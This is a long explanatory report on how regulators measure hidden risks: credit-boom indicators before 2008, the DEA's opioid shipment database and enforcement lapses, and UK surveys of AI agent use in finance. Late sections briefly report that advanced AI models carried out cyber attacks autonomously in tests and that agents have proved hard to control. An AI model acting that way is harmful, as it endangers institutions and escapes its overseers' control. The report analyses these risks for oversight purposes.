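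The SRISK rankings for early 2005, calculated afterwards, placed Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac, Morgan Stanley, Bear Stearns and Lehman among the largest contributors to systemic risk. By the end of 2008, all five had failed, been sold in a rescue or taken public money. However, the total for the system began to worsen only in July 2007, when mortgage lenders were already failing.

That delay follows from the formula. If a boom lifts the example firm's equity from 100 to 150 while its debt stays at 900, its SRISK drops from 26 to 3, even if the boom has made a crash more likely. SRISK is therefore better at identifying which firms a crash would hit than at warning of the crash. The credit-to-GDP gap can help detect a boom, but it can't identify which banks are in danger.

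### What people knew before 2008

Economists had linked credit booms to bank failures before the 2008 crisis. The Basel Committee credits Claudio Borio and Philip Lowe, of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), with first showing in 2002 that the credit-to-GDP gap could predict banking crises. The BIS serves the world's central banks but has no regulatory power.

In August 2005 the IMF's chief economist, Raghuram Rajan, warned central bankers about risks in the financial system at their annual meeting in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. He was giving his personal views in a speech, *The Greenspan Era* (Rajan, 2005). According to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011), he said that financial innovation could leave countries more exposed to turmoil, that incentives to take risks were growing, and that a loss of confidence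 could freeze lending between banks. He thought a severe downturn was unlikely but would be very costly.

The Week's *How an Indian predicted at Jackson Hole a future danger the world* (2026) recalls that the warning was dismissed. Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, told the meeting that the paper's premise was largely misguided. The IMF put the speech on its website, but the IMF Independent Evaluation Office found that it did not influence the organisation's work programme or main reports.

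Those reports remained optimistic, and in April 2007 the IMF said that risks to the world economy had declined since the previous September. Its separate reports on financial stability mentioned many of the dangers that later materialised, but in general terms, without estimates of their size, and alongside reassurances that the system was sound. Some insiders objected, including a member of the IMF's board who said in spring 2005 that the staff's favourable assessment merely described "the calm before the storm".

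### Why the warnings did not lead to action

According to the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, missing data explain little of the IMF's failure to warn clearly. The IMF had figures on credit growth and household debt but ignored or misread them. In April 2008, without any new access to data, it estimated that financial losses could reach $1 trillion, and senior officials in some rich countries called the estimate alarmist. In their reply, IMF staff (2011) accepted that they had failed to warn clearly but thought that supervisors' reluctance to share data deserved more weight. Better data on individual banks might have changed some minds, but figures on total credit were public, and the IMF had warned about poorer countries using less information.

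People disagreed about what the figures meant. Most IMF staff thought that banks had become safer by packaging loans into securities and selling them to investors who could better bear the risk. In April 2006 the IMF noted that more Americans were taking out unconventional mortgages, a leading indicator of trouble, but it expected a housing slowdown to do little damage to the financial system, partly because default rates had been low. Default rates are a lagging indicator, because a borrower who can't pay can usually sell or refinance while house prices are rising. The IMF had also left rich countries out of the exercise it set up after the Asian crisis of the 1990s to spot vulnerable economies, so the exercise didn't cover the places where the 2008 crisis began.

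No one had the job of acting on a danger to the whole system. The BIS and the IMF could only advise governments, while national regulators mostly oversaw particular kinds of firm. Even inside the IMF, it was unclear who should follow up Rajan's concerns, and some staff told the evaluators that colleagues resented him taking the lead on financial issues.

Acting early would also have been difficult. In the year to mid-2003, the US credit-to-GDP gap already averaged 9.3 percentage points, which would have warranted a capital buffer of 2.3%. A regulator who imposed it would have had to defend more expensive loans for four years while banks made good profits and nothing went wrong. At the IMF, several senior staff said that strong dissent could "ruin one's career", whereas nobody was penalized for a conventional assessment that proved wrong.

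Finally, no one had agreed in advance how large the gap had to be before a regulator should respond, so an official who doubted a warning could always wait for another quarter's figures.

The mistaken beliefs probably mattered most. A regulator with full powers who shared the IMF's confidence in the markets would not have used those powers. An agreed threshold might have helped even then, because the regulator would have had to explain in public why it thought this boom was different.

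### How the gap has performed

The British figures make the credit-to-GDP gap look like a better predictor than it is, because the Basel Committee chose the thresholds after the crisis. One of its criteria was that the buffer should reach its maximum before crises like the American one of 2007. The British gap averaged 10.03 points in the year before the crisis, just above the upper threshold of 10, but this close fit to past data is not a successful forecast.

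The Committee also reports crises that the gap failed to signal. Germany's gap averaged −11 points in the year before its banks got into trouble in 2007. The banks had lost money on assets abroad, and the gap tracks only debts owed by domestic borrowers. The gap also could not have warned of Silicon Valley Bank's failure in 2023, which came from interest rates rather than a national credit boom.

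False alarms take longer to judge. Australia's gap was 17 points in 2007, and the country avoided a banking crisis, though its government guaranteed bank borrowing in 2008. Spain's gap reached 50 points in 2009, and the Committee's 2010 table still treated the country as free of crisis. In 2012, Spain needed European money to rescue its banks. Its central bank had made banks set aside provisions in good years from 2000 onwards, but these were far too small for the losses that followed. China's gap reached about 30 points in 2016. The country has not had a national banking crisis since, but the state owns the largest banks and can support them for a long time.

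Much of the criticism concerns the trend. A long boom raises it, so the next boom can go undetected. Britain's trend rose from 110% of GDP in early 1999 to 150% in mid-2009. If the trend stayed near 150% while credit fell to 125% and then jumped to 145%, the gap would remain negative throughout the new boom. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *The Countercyclical Capital Buffer* (2016) adds that other ways of estimating the trend would have given Australia different signals about when to raise the buffer and by how much. In 2018 the economist James Hamilton argued that nobody should use the Hodrick-Prescott filter, because it can create patterns that are not in the data.

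Economists at the BIS have defended the gap on practical grounds. *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers* accepts many of the criticisms but calls the gap a robust single indicator across many countries and crises. Mathias Drehmann and James Yetman, replying to Hamilton, agreed that the filter was flawed but found that no alternative they tested predicted crises better. But Wezel (2019), in *Conceptual Issues in Calibrating the Basel III Countercyclical Capital Buffer*, found that in EU countries the gap was not always the best guide to the capital banks would need to cover loan losses. These findings justify watching the gap but not letting it set the buffer automatically, and the Basel Committee never proposed an automatic rule.

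Some regulators now rely less on spotting booms and keep the countercyclical capital buffer above zero even when risks look ordinary. The Basel Committee reviewed this practice in 2024, according to A&O Shearman's *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision Publishes Report on Countercyclical Capital Buffer* (2024). It leaves capital to release when the shock is something other than a credit bust. Britain cut its buffer from 1% to zero in March 2020 because of the pandemic. If it had set the buffer by the credit-to-GDP gap, it would have had nothing to cut, since British credit was then well below trend.

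### Power to warn and power to act

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee made that cut. Its legal duty includes identifying and monitoring systemic risks and "taking action to remove or reduce" them, according to the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) for July. The committee sets the countercyclical buffer itself and can order regulators to limit risky mortgage lending. On many other matters it makes recommendations, and the regulators must comply or explain why not.

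The European Systemic Risk Board, which the EU set up after the crisis, can issue warnings and recommendations but cannot impose measures such as capital requirements. In 2016 it warned eight countries about their housing markets. A government or regulator that receives a recommendation has to act on it or justify not acting. The governors of national central banks are voting members of the board, so some may have to approve criticism of their own countries.

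In the United States, the Financial Stability Oversight Council brings together the heads of the main regulators under the Treasury secretary. The Office of Financial Research supplies it with data and analysis. The council can make recommendations, and its one strong power is to put a large non-bank firm under the Federal Reserve's supervision. It did this to four firms in 2013 and 2014. The insurer MetLife successfully challenged the decision in court, and the council had released the other three by the end of 2018. In December 2025 the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the council would pay more attention to economic growth and to rules that hold it back.

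Britain is changing the tools of its Financial Policy Committee more than the committee itself. In July 2026 the committee kept the countercyclical buffer at 2%, its setting for ordinary times, and said it wanted eventually to replace the separate capital buffers with a single one that it could release in a crisis. It also planned to consult on removing the countercyclical part of the leverage requirement, which limits a bank's total assets relative to its capital regardless of how risky the assets look. A larger releasable buffer would reduce the damage from a boom the committee missed. Removing the countercyclical part of the leverage requirement would put more weight on estimates of how risky each asset is, and before 2008 those estimates were badly wrong for mortgage securities. The November edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) says that the capital review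 is complete. It also warns that links across the global financial system are deepening, partly through the financing of AI, which makes it more likely that several weak points will fail at once.

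## Opioid shipments in the United States: complete data, little action

Before 2008 the IMF could only advise governments about the credit boom. The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) had much more power over prescription opioids, painkillers such as oxycodone and hydrocodone. It registered every company that made or sold them, set a yearly limit on production, could immediately suspend a pharmacy's right to sell them, and received records of nearly every shipment. Yet it raised the production limit for oxycodone more than fourfold between 2002 and 2013, while the death rate from opioid overdoses almost doubled.

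### What companies had to report

Under the Controlled Substances Act of 1970, only people and firms registered with the DEA may handle opioids. Manufacturers and distributors (the wholesalers that supply pharmacies) must report their transactions to a DEA database called ARCOS (Automation of Reports and Consolidated Orders System). *Drug Control* (2020), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, counts about 1,250 reporting companies and more than 72 million transactions a year. The duty to report dates from the late 1970s, according to the Justice Department Inspector General's *Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Regulatory and Enforcement Efforts* (2019).

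The records show which company sold which drug to whom, and how much. When a manufacturer sells to a distributor, both report the sale, so the DEA can compare their reports. ARCOS omits some opioids, such as tramadol and certain codeine cough syrups. It also doesn't track drugs beyond the pharmacy, so it can't show which doctor wrote a prescription or who took the pills. States hold that information, and some make it hard for federal investigators to get. But for oxycodone and hydrocodone, ARCOS covered almost the whole legal supply.

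Companies report to ARCOS after a sale, monthly or quarterly. They must separately tell the DEA about suspicious orders, meaning orders that are unusual in size or frequency or depart from a customer's normal pattern. A distributor that finds an order suspicious must not fill it. In principle, the distributor stops a bad order before it ships, and the DEA can use ARCOS to find the ones the distributor missed.

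### Pills per resident

The *Washington Post* counted about 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills in the ARCOS records for 2006 to 2012. The table compares that total with figures for West Virginia from the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Red Flags and Warning Signs Ignored* (2018). The last column is calculated by division.

| Place | Period | Pills | Residents | Pills per resident per year |
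|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2006–2012 | 76 billion | 305 million | 36 |
| West Virginia | 2007–2012 | 780 million | 1.8 million | 72 |
| Williamson | Ten years | 20.8 million | 3,000 | 690 |
| Kermit, one pharmacy | Two years | Nearly 9 million | 406 | 11,000 |

The Kermit pharmacy received enough pills for every resident of the town to take 30 a day. Many of its customers came from elsewhere, but even if it had served all of the roughly 27,000 people in the surrounding county, its deliveries would have averaged about 167 pills per person per year, more than four times the national average for all pharmacies combined.

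A pharmacy in Kermit, a village of 400 people, ranked 22nd in the country for hydrocodone pills received in 2006, according to PBS's *Drug distributors missed suspicious opioid sales to West Virginia, lawmakers say*. Simply sorting pharmacies by volume would have shown it near the top of the list.

### Shipments and deaths

OxyContin, a slow-release oxycodone pill, went on sale in 1996. Prescriptions for pain unrelated to cancer rose from about 670,000 in 1997 to 6.2 million in 2002, and emergency visits for oxycodone overdoses more than doubled between 1998 and 2000. The death rate from all opioids rose more slowly at first, by about 40% between 1999 and 2002.

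National sales of opioid painkillers and deaths involving them rose together, both roughly quadrupling between 1999 and 2010, so the yearly totals don't clearly show shipments rising before deaths. Shipment figures were available sooner, though, because death certificates take a long time to collect and code. When the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published both series in November 2011, it had sales for 2010 but deaths only up to 2008.

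The next table uses the DEA's production limit for oxycodone as a rough stand-in for shipments. The death rates are per 100,000 people and come from the public health agency. A death involving two drugs counts in both of the last two columns.

| Year | Oxycodone limit (kg) | Deaths, all opioids | Deaths, heroin | Deaths, fentanyl and similar drugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 34,482 | 4.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
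| 2013 | 153,750 | 7.9 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| 2016 | 139,150 | 13.3 | 4.9 | 6.2 |
| 2017 | 101,500 | 14.9 | 4.9 | 9.0 |

After 2013 the limit fell, but deaths rose faster than ever because heroin and illegally made fentanyl had taken over. Smuggled drugs aren't reported to ARCOS, so the DEA's input indicator no longer covered most of the hazard. The total opioid death rate grew by about 17% a year from 2013 to 2017. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General mistakenly gives 71% a year for all opioid deaths, a figure that fits only deaths from fentanyl and similar drugs.

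The pills had still helped create the later problem. Nearly 80% of people who began misusing illegal opioids in the 2000s had started with a prescription opioid. Cutting the supply of pills doesn't cure people who are already dependent. The DEA made its first large cut to the oxycodone limit in 2017, lowering it by about a quarter. By then, many of those at risk were buying from dealers.

### Why the DEA did not act sooner

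The DEA did see some of the danger. Starting in 2005, it met with distributors individually and showed them which of their customers had worrying orders. In 2007 and 2008, it reached settlements with the three largest distributors over alleged violations, and two of them paid multimillion-dollar fines. The House Energy and Commerce Committee found that the distributors kept shipping large volumes to West Virginia anyway.

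The DEA mostly consulted ARCOS after something else had made it suspicious. Headquarters prepared packages of data on possible targets, but it waited for a full year's reports first, so a problem that emerged in early 2018 might not reach investigators until 2019. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General blames the mixture of monthly and quarterly reporting. That explains a wait of some months, but the DEA could still have checked the data every quarter. GAO found that by 2019 the DEA was using an algorithm each quarter to compare purchases in an area with its population, but had no automated system that continually flagged unusual transactions.

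The DEA handled suspicious order reports even less carefully. It built a central database for them in 2008, but nearly all companies sent their reports to local DEA offices, which didn't upload them. Only eight of about 1,400 manufacturers and distributors had reports in the database, and all eight had signed agreements with the DEA after earlier violations. When the inspector general's staff asked local offices for the other reports, nobody could find them. GAO learned that some offices kept their reports on paper in accordion folders.

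Many of the reports weren't much use either. Companies chose their own definitions of "unusual" and didn't have to give a reason. Some of the distributors that the House committee examined reported orders after shipping them, when it was too late to stop the shipments.

Local investigators also had little time to follow up leads. Headquarters gave each office a list of inspections and judged the office by whether it finished them. One office ran a campaign against pharmacies that sold large amounts of pills, and 134 registrants gave up their registrations. The manager in charge told the inspector general that her superiors didn't appreciate the work and just wanted the list completed.

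### Fewer emergency suspensions

The DEA's strongest enforcement tool is the immediate suspension order, which takes effect before any hearing and stops a company, pharmacy or doctor from handling controlled drugs. The agency issued 59 of these orders in the 2011 fiscal year, 45 in 2012, 14 in 2013 and only 5 in 2015.

Most of the fall in the orders came before a 2016 law made them harder to justify, so the law can't have caused it. The law required the DEA to show a substantial likelihood of an immediate threat of death, serious harm or drug abuse. The peak was partly due to two big operations in Florida that ended in 2012. In February of that year, a judge temporarily blocked a suspension of Cardinal Health, one of the three largest distributors, because the DEA had presented too little evidence. A manager involved in the case said the orders slowed down afterwards. Relations between DEA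 investigators and lawyers were so bad that some investigators hesitated to send cases to the lawyers.

The alternative was an ordinary order to show cause, under which the accused could keep trading until the case ended. Between 2010 and 2017 the head of the DEA took an average of 302 days to decide such a case after receiving the judge's recommendation.

### A limit that followed demand

No level of shipments required the DEA to investigate. In 2015 GAO asked it to give distributors clearer guidance on suspicious orders, and the DEA replied that it couldn't be more specific without setting "arbitrary thresholds". This objection has some merit, because a pharmacy beside a cancer hospital will need far more opioids than one beside a school. But a threshold can trigger a review instead of a ban, as the yellow card does on Danish pig farms. A rule requiring the DEA to inspect the 100 largest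 buyers of hydrocodone every year would have sent an inspector to Kermit on the basis of the 2006 figures.

The oxycodone production limit was binding, but the DEA set it partly from official estimates of medical need. If doctors prescribed too much, the apparent need rose, and the limit could rise with it. The DEA's rules let it consider "any relevant factor", so it could have taken misuse into account at any time. The DEA did not name diversion (the movement of legal drugs into illegal use) as a specific factor until 2018.

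Distributors had their own thresholds, but these did little good if nobody enforced them. The broadcaster VOA reported that McKesson, another of the three largest distributors, sent one Kermit pharmacy an average of 9,650 hydrocodone pills a day in 2007. At that rate, a month's shipments were about 36 times the company's own monthly threshold.

### Medical need and the distributors' defence

The companies argued that doctors had written the prescriptions and the government had set the limits. Distributors said they didn't create demand and only filled orders from licensed pharmacies. Manufacturers said they had followed the DEA's quotas and rules, according to Quartz's *DEA oversight of pharmacies failed as US opioid crisis worsened*.

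The national total isn't enough to refute them. Thirty-six pills per person per year is about what the country would use if 3% of people took three a day, and many people have severe pain. Cutting the supply can also hurt patients. The US drug regulator warned in 2019 that suddenly stopping these drugs had led to withdrawal, uncontrolled pain and suicide. Opioid prescriptions fell by more than 36% between January 2017 and August 2019, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Drug Enforcement Administration allowed huge growth in painkiller supply as overdose deaths* (2019).

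Medical need is a very poor explanation for the shipments to Kermit. By the same arithmetic, 15% of the county would have had to take three pills a day from a single pharmacy. Gregg Harper, who led the congressional inquiry's hearings, also pointed out that distributors had a legal duty to know their customers (U.S. House of Representatives, 2018).

Their other defence, that each distributor saw only its own sales, was stronger. If a pharmacy bought 20,000 pills a month from each of five distributors, each would see an ordinary customer, and only the DEA could see the total of 100,000. Distributors had asked for combined figures that didn't name their competitors. The DEA gave them a limited search tool in 2018 but resisted adding more detail because it feared they would use the data to study one another's business.

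This doesn't excuse the worst cases, where one company's sales were alarming by themselves. KALW (2018) reported that Miami-Luken, a regional distributor, supplied 5,624 pills for every resident of Kermit in 2008.

### The release of the data in 2019

The public couldn't see the shipment records either, except for much of West Virginia's data, which a court there had released. Reports in the *Charleston Gazette-Mail* and the *Washington Post* then helped prompt the congressional inquiry in 2017.

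Meanwhile, nearly 1,300 states, counties and other public bodies were suing the drug companies. They obtained ARCOS data for their cases, but the trial judge barred them from making it public. The *Post* and the *Gazette-Mail*'s owner challenged the order. The government argued that publication could compromise investigations, according to Claims Journal's *US Appeals Court Says Judge Went Too Far on Drug Data Order* (2019). On 20 June 2019 the appeals court ruled that the DEA hadn't shown good cause for secrecy, according to Bloomberg Law's *Washington Post Wins Right to Access DEA's Opioid Database* (2019). One of the three judges dissented, seeing no harm in leaving the order in place while the trial judge tried to arrange a settlement.

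The trial judge then released the records through 2012. They were more than six years old by then, which weakens the claim that releasing them would have endangered current investigations. The release also came too late to stop the shipments they described.

### How the DEA uses ARCOS now

In October 2018 Congress ordered the DEA to create a central database of suspicious orders and to show distributors how much each pharmacy was buying in total. The database opened a year later and required companies to give a reason for each report, though they could still report in other ways. At first, the search tool let a distributor look up only one pharmacy at a time, and each company had only one login. By May 2021 the DEA had dealt with all the faults GAO had listed.

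The DEA also introduced an analysis system in February 2021 that helps staff find outliers and regional trends in sales of opioids and stimulants. An automated portal now sends leads to local offices. In a settlement completed in 2022, the three largest distributors agreed to pay up to $21 billion and to set up an independent clearinghouse that combines their data, so a pharmacy can no longer hide its total by splitting orders among them.

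GAO has marked all four of its recommendations as carried out, including one to set targets for results. The DEA had first proposed to measure its success by the number of leads that started or helped an investigation. GAO objected that this would measure the agency's activity, not whether less of the drug supply was being diverted.

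## How UK financial regulators track AI in banks and insurers

The Bank of England supervises banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how financial firms treat customers and behave in markets. Every two years, they survey the industry about its AI systems. They ask firms because they have nothing for AI comparable to the record of nearly every opioid shipment that the US Drug Enforcement Administration received. They published the fourth edition of the survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October 2026. It covers how widely firms use AI and how far they let it act without a person's approval.

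### What firms reported in 2026

Of the 196 firms that responded to the survey, including banks, insurers and investment firms, 86% used AI. Only 105 completed the full questionnaire, which had the detailed questions about AI agents. Of those 105 firms, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the shares for four levels of autonomy. The last column is calculated from those shares.

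| What the agents may do | Share of firms | Number of firms |
|---|---|---|
| Support decisions | 80% | 84 |
| Carry out actions within fixed rules | 46% | 48 |
| Act with conditional autonomy (certain actions need a person's approval) | 22% | 23 |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% | 2 |

The survey counts systems that only advise as agents, as the first row shows, so the 80% figure is a poor guide to autonomy. A firm can appear in several rows, so between 46% and 70% of these firms let an agent act.

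Firms mostly used agents for office productivity and coding. About 16% had agents that communicated with customers automatically, and 34% either had them or planned to. No more than 9% already let agents execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers, or planned to in the coming year.

The regulators also asked how material each AI system was. According to The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk*, the 2024 survey defined a system as having low materiality if it affected few customers, worked in a low-risk part of the business or didn't handle many assets. Firms rate their own systems, so they would have a reason to give lower ratings if a high one brought closer supervision.

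Outside suppliers provided 39% of all the AI systems in the 2026 survey, but 53% of those that firms rated highly material. The top ten respondents had 43% of all the systems and 62% of the highly material ones, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). If two of those ten skipped the next survey, the number of highly material systems could fall by about an eighth even if no bank had switched any off.

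The percentages for agents, by contrast, weight a small broker and a large bank equally. If nine of the 105 firms let agents make payments, they would be a small minority, but it would matter a great deal if they were the nine largest.

### Why the survey can't yet show a trend

The share of responding firms using AI was 58% in 2022, 75% in 2024 and 86% in 2026. AI use has almost certainly grown, but the regulators warned against comparing the figures directly. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) explains that the mix of respondents and the scope of the questions had changed, and that the results describe the participating firms, not the whole sector. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports 118 respondents, so the 2026 group must include many new firms.

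The figures for autonomy are even easier to misread. In 2024 the survey found that 2% of AI uses had fully autonomous decision-making, according to Lewis Silkin's *FCA and Bank of England release insights on use of AI* (2024). The 2026 figure for broad autonomy is also 2%, but of firms rather than AI uses. Suppose 100 firms have 20 AI systems each, and 40 of the 2,000 systems (2%) are fully autonomous. The share of firms with an autonomous system could be 2%, if two firms own all 40, or 40%, if 40 firms own one each. The two surveys would therefore be consistent with a large rise in autonomy, a large fall or no change.

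Using the same definitions next time would solve part of this problem. But the share of firms with agents will soon stop being informative, because it can rise only 20 more percentage points. A bank that went from five agents to 500 would still count as one firm with agents. To detect that growth, regulators would need to count agents or, better still, the actions they take and the money they move.

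The survey also relies on firms' descriptions of their own controls. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that participants at its meetings with firms in late 2025 said agents were straining the idea of a "human in the loop". A clerk can check each of 20 payments a day that an agent submits for approval, but would probably approve most of them unread if there were 2,000, and the bank could still truthfully report that a person approves every payment. Although 94% of firms in the full survey had firm-wide policies, principles or standards for AI, only about half reported monitoring their AI systems continuously.

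### Information between surveys

Two years is a long time to wait between measurements of AI use. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most chatbots, accounted for 17% of reported uses of AI in 2024. In 2026, generative AI accounted for 56% of reported systems. The two categories differ slightly, but they overlap so much that most of the increase is probably real.

Reports of failures could fill part of the gap. In October 2026 the FCA said that its existing rules on reporting major incidents would extend to significant AI failures and near misses. A near miss gives warning before any customer has lost money, as leaks at BP's refinery did before the explosion. But firms can report only the near misses they notice, so those with the weakest monitoring may report the fewest.

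In November 2026, the FCA launched the AI Spotlight Observatory, a public database with examples of AI use from more than 200 organisations. Firms apply to appear in it, and it is meant to help others learn from them. It is therefore useful for seeing what is possible, but not for estimating how much of the industry depends on AI.

### The Financial Stability Board's indicators

Other countries have the same difficulties. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities but can't impose rules on them, surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Its *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) reports that a large majority collected data on AI adoption, most often through surveys. Some used the definition of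 AI from the EU's AI Act or the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Others had their own definition, and a few had none. If one country counts an old statistical model for scoring loans as AI and another doesn't, the same bank could be a heavy user in the first and a non-user in the second.

Most of this reporting is voluntary, and authorities usually collect it ad hoc. Just over half of the supervisors that gather such data publish totals.

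The Financial Stability Board recommends that authorities use both direct and proxy indicators. The number of AI systems a bank runs would be a direct measure of adoption. Job advertisements, which some authorities already analyse, are a proxy. They are cheap to collect and don't depend on a bank's cooperation, but they can miss the firms that rely most on outside suppliers, because a bank that rents its models may hire few AI specialists.

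Measuring AI adoption is easier than measuring the dangers it brings. The table summarises what the authorities told the board about four of these dangers.

| Danger | What authorities collect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on a few suppliers | Survey answers on the use of outside models and applications | Only a few ask how critical the AI is |
| Firms making the same trades | Firms' rankings of the risk, conversations with traders | Few authorities collect anything |
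| Cyber attacks | General reports of cyber incidents | AI's part in an incident is hard to identify |
| Faulty models and weak governance | Survey answers on controls, supervisors' discussions with firms | Good procedures on paper don't show how a model behaves |

For suppliers, the board also suggests indicators of how critical a service is, how concentrated the market is and how easily a firm could switch. The UK survey already covers some of this. The three largest cloud and computing companies accounted for 79% of the relationships firms reported with such suppliers, and the three largest sellers of access to AI models accounted for 54%. Firms said many of their cloud services were highly critical and hard to replace, but only a minority had tested a plan for leaving.

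These shares may understate the concentration because different suppliers can rely on the same developer. Suppose ten banks buy fraud detection from ten small vendors, all of which rent the same model from one developer. A list of the banks' direct suppliers would show ten companies with a tenth of the market each, but a fault in the model could disable all ten systems. About a third of respondents to the UK survey said they couldn't see enough of how their suppliers' AI systems worked, and many may therefore not know which model they depend on.

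In June 2026 the board consulted on twelve "sound practices" for firms managing AI risks, including the growing ability of advanced models to find security flaws. These practices may reduce the danger, but they don't give regulators a way to measure it.

### The argument over AI stress tests

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee, which scrutinises financial regulators, accused them of taking a "wait and see" approach to AI. It said the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority must run AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for AI-driven market shocks.

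Sarah Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the accusation in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, a letter dated 1 April. She agreed that stress tests were valuable but did not promise a separate one for AI. The Bank was working through a range of scenarios for AI investment, development and adoption, which would feed into its broader stress tests. It was also adding AI to its tests of how the financial system would cope with cyber attacks and operational failures.

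The Bank has a reasonable case, because a stress test needs estimates of how much each bank would lose and there is no past AI crisis to base them on. But even a crude test could have been useful. It would have required banks to find out which of their important functions rely on the same few models, which a scenario exercise inside the Bank doesn't do.

The Bank is also working with foreign counterparts on simulations of AI agents that trade in financial markets. They want to know when such agents would start to herd, buying or selling together and so making a price swing worse. Breeden wrote that the work could explore how to prevent this, for example by changing the goals that firms give their agents.

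A simplified calculation shows why herding matters. Suppose 100 agents each place an order of £1 million and are equally likely to buy or sell. If they decide independently, most of the orders cancel out. The typical imbalance (the standard deviation of all the orders added together) is:

typical imbalance = order size × √(n + n × (n − 1) × correlation)

Here *n* is the number of agents, and correlation runs from 0 if they decide independently to 1 if they always agree.

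| Correlation between the agents | Typical imbalance |
|---|---|
| 0 | £10 million |
| 0.1 | £33 million |
| 0.5 | £71 million |
| 1 | £100 million |

The imbalance that other traders have to absorb more than triples at a correlation of only 0.1, even though no agent trades more than before. The share of firms with agents, which the UK survey measures, would be the same in every row.

Simulations can identify the conditions that produce herding, but not whether real markets meet them. To find that out, regulators would need to know which models trading firms use, what instructions the firms give them and how much money the agents control. Few firms plan to let agents execute trades in the next year, so regulators still have time to start collecting this information before it matters.

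Some herding could also start outside the firms that regulators survey. Four in five less-experienced investors aged 18 to 40 have used AI to help them invest, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). If a popular chatbot gave them all similar answers in a falling market, many might sell at once, and a survey of banks' own systems wouldn't reveal that risk beforehand. AI tools that give general information instead of personal recommendations currently fall entirely outside financial regulation.

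### From banks' own AI to attackers' AI

In April, Breeden wrote that financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that would endanger the system, though the risk could grow quickly. By July the Bank was more worried about how outsiders might use AI. Its governor, Andrew Bailey (2026), told the Treasury Committee that the newest models had carried out cyber attacks on their own in test environments. This did not prove that they could reliably break into a well-defended bank, but he warned that the remaining limits might not last.

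The Bank's Financial Policy Committee used three scenarios to explore whether attackers or defenders would gain more. Even without an attack, AI could cause trouble by finding flaws faster than firms can safely fix them. The AI developer Anthropic claimed that by 22 May 2026 one of its models had found 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software. If a bank learns of 500 flaws in its systems each month and fixes 400, its backlog grows by 100 a month, even if it has never fixed so many before. If it hurries, a faulty fix could cause an outage. A count of unfixed serious flaws would measure this backlog directly.

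Bailey said the Bank's future cyber stress tests would probably put more weight on attacks that hit many firms at once or spread through shared suppliers. This partly meets what the MPs wanted, but only for cyber risk.

Firms share the concern, and in the 2026 survey they named the amplification of cyber risk as the most significant danger to the financial system from widespread AI. About 57% rated the risk of AI-related cyber threats being exploited at scale as high or severe now, and 80% gave it those ratings for the next one to three years. These ratings are opinions. Counting firms' own AI systems can't measure this risk, because a bank that uses no AI can still be attacked by someone who does.

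The Bank of England's stability report of 26 November was more pessimistic than Breeden's letter. The Bank said that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them, and that advances in AI were making cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat to financial stability. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Financial Policy Committee also examined what could happen when agents at different institutions react to similar information.

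A more pessimistic assessment hasn't led to calls for new rules. In a speech published on 11 November, Jonathan Hall, an outgoing member of the committee, said that delegating to an agent with different aims is an old problem in finance, and did not ask for new regulations. The FCA told MPs in October that it wasn't seeking new powers over AI for now.

### Suppliers that regulators can now oversee

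The Treasury Committee had more success with its other demand, that the government designate the major AI and cloud providers as "critical third parties" by the end of 2026. These are suppliers whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system. Rules for them came into force in January 2025, but in April 2026 the government still hadn't named any.

The first four critical third parties came under supervision on 13 July 2026. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) lists them as the British or European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. Wraight's *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026) reports that the Treasury added five more in November, including the asset manager BlackRock and the data company Bloomberg. The EU had designated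 19 suppliers under its own version of the scheme by July.

Designation lets regulators gather information from a supplier, assess how well it could withstand disruption and enforce rules on it. They can then compare this information with what banks report, much as Danish officials can check a farm's antibiotic use through its pharmacy. But the powers cover only the supplier's systemic services to finance, according to the National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System* (2026). If a bank and a hospital rely on the same cloud company, the financial regulators can examine its services to the bank but not to the hospital.

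The first four designations reflected the industry's dependence on cloud computing, which is older and better documented than its dependence on particular AI models. Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026) reports that the Treasury Committee welcomed the designations but said the government might also need to designate specific AI firms as their use in finance grows. To judge when an AI developer has become critical, the Treasury would need to know which important services would stop if the developer's models failed, including models that banks use through other vendors.

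## Developers' usage records and public registries of agent tools

UK regulators learn about AI agents mostly by asking the firms that use them. An AI developer can observe much of that use directly, because its customers' requests pass through its systems. Outsiders see far less, but programmers publish many of the tools that agents use, and anyone can count those.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed the company's records from Claude Code, its coding agent, and from its API, through which other companies build the Claude models into their products. Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from start to finish. In the API records, it sees tool calls, which are single actions such as running a command or sending a message, but can't reliably tell which calls belong to the same task.

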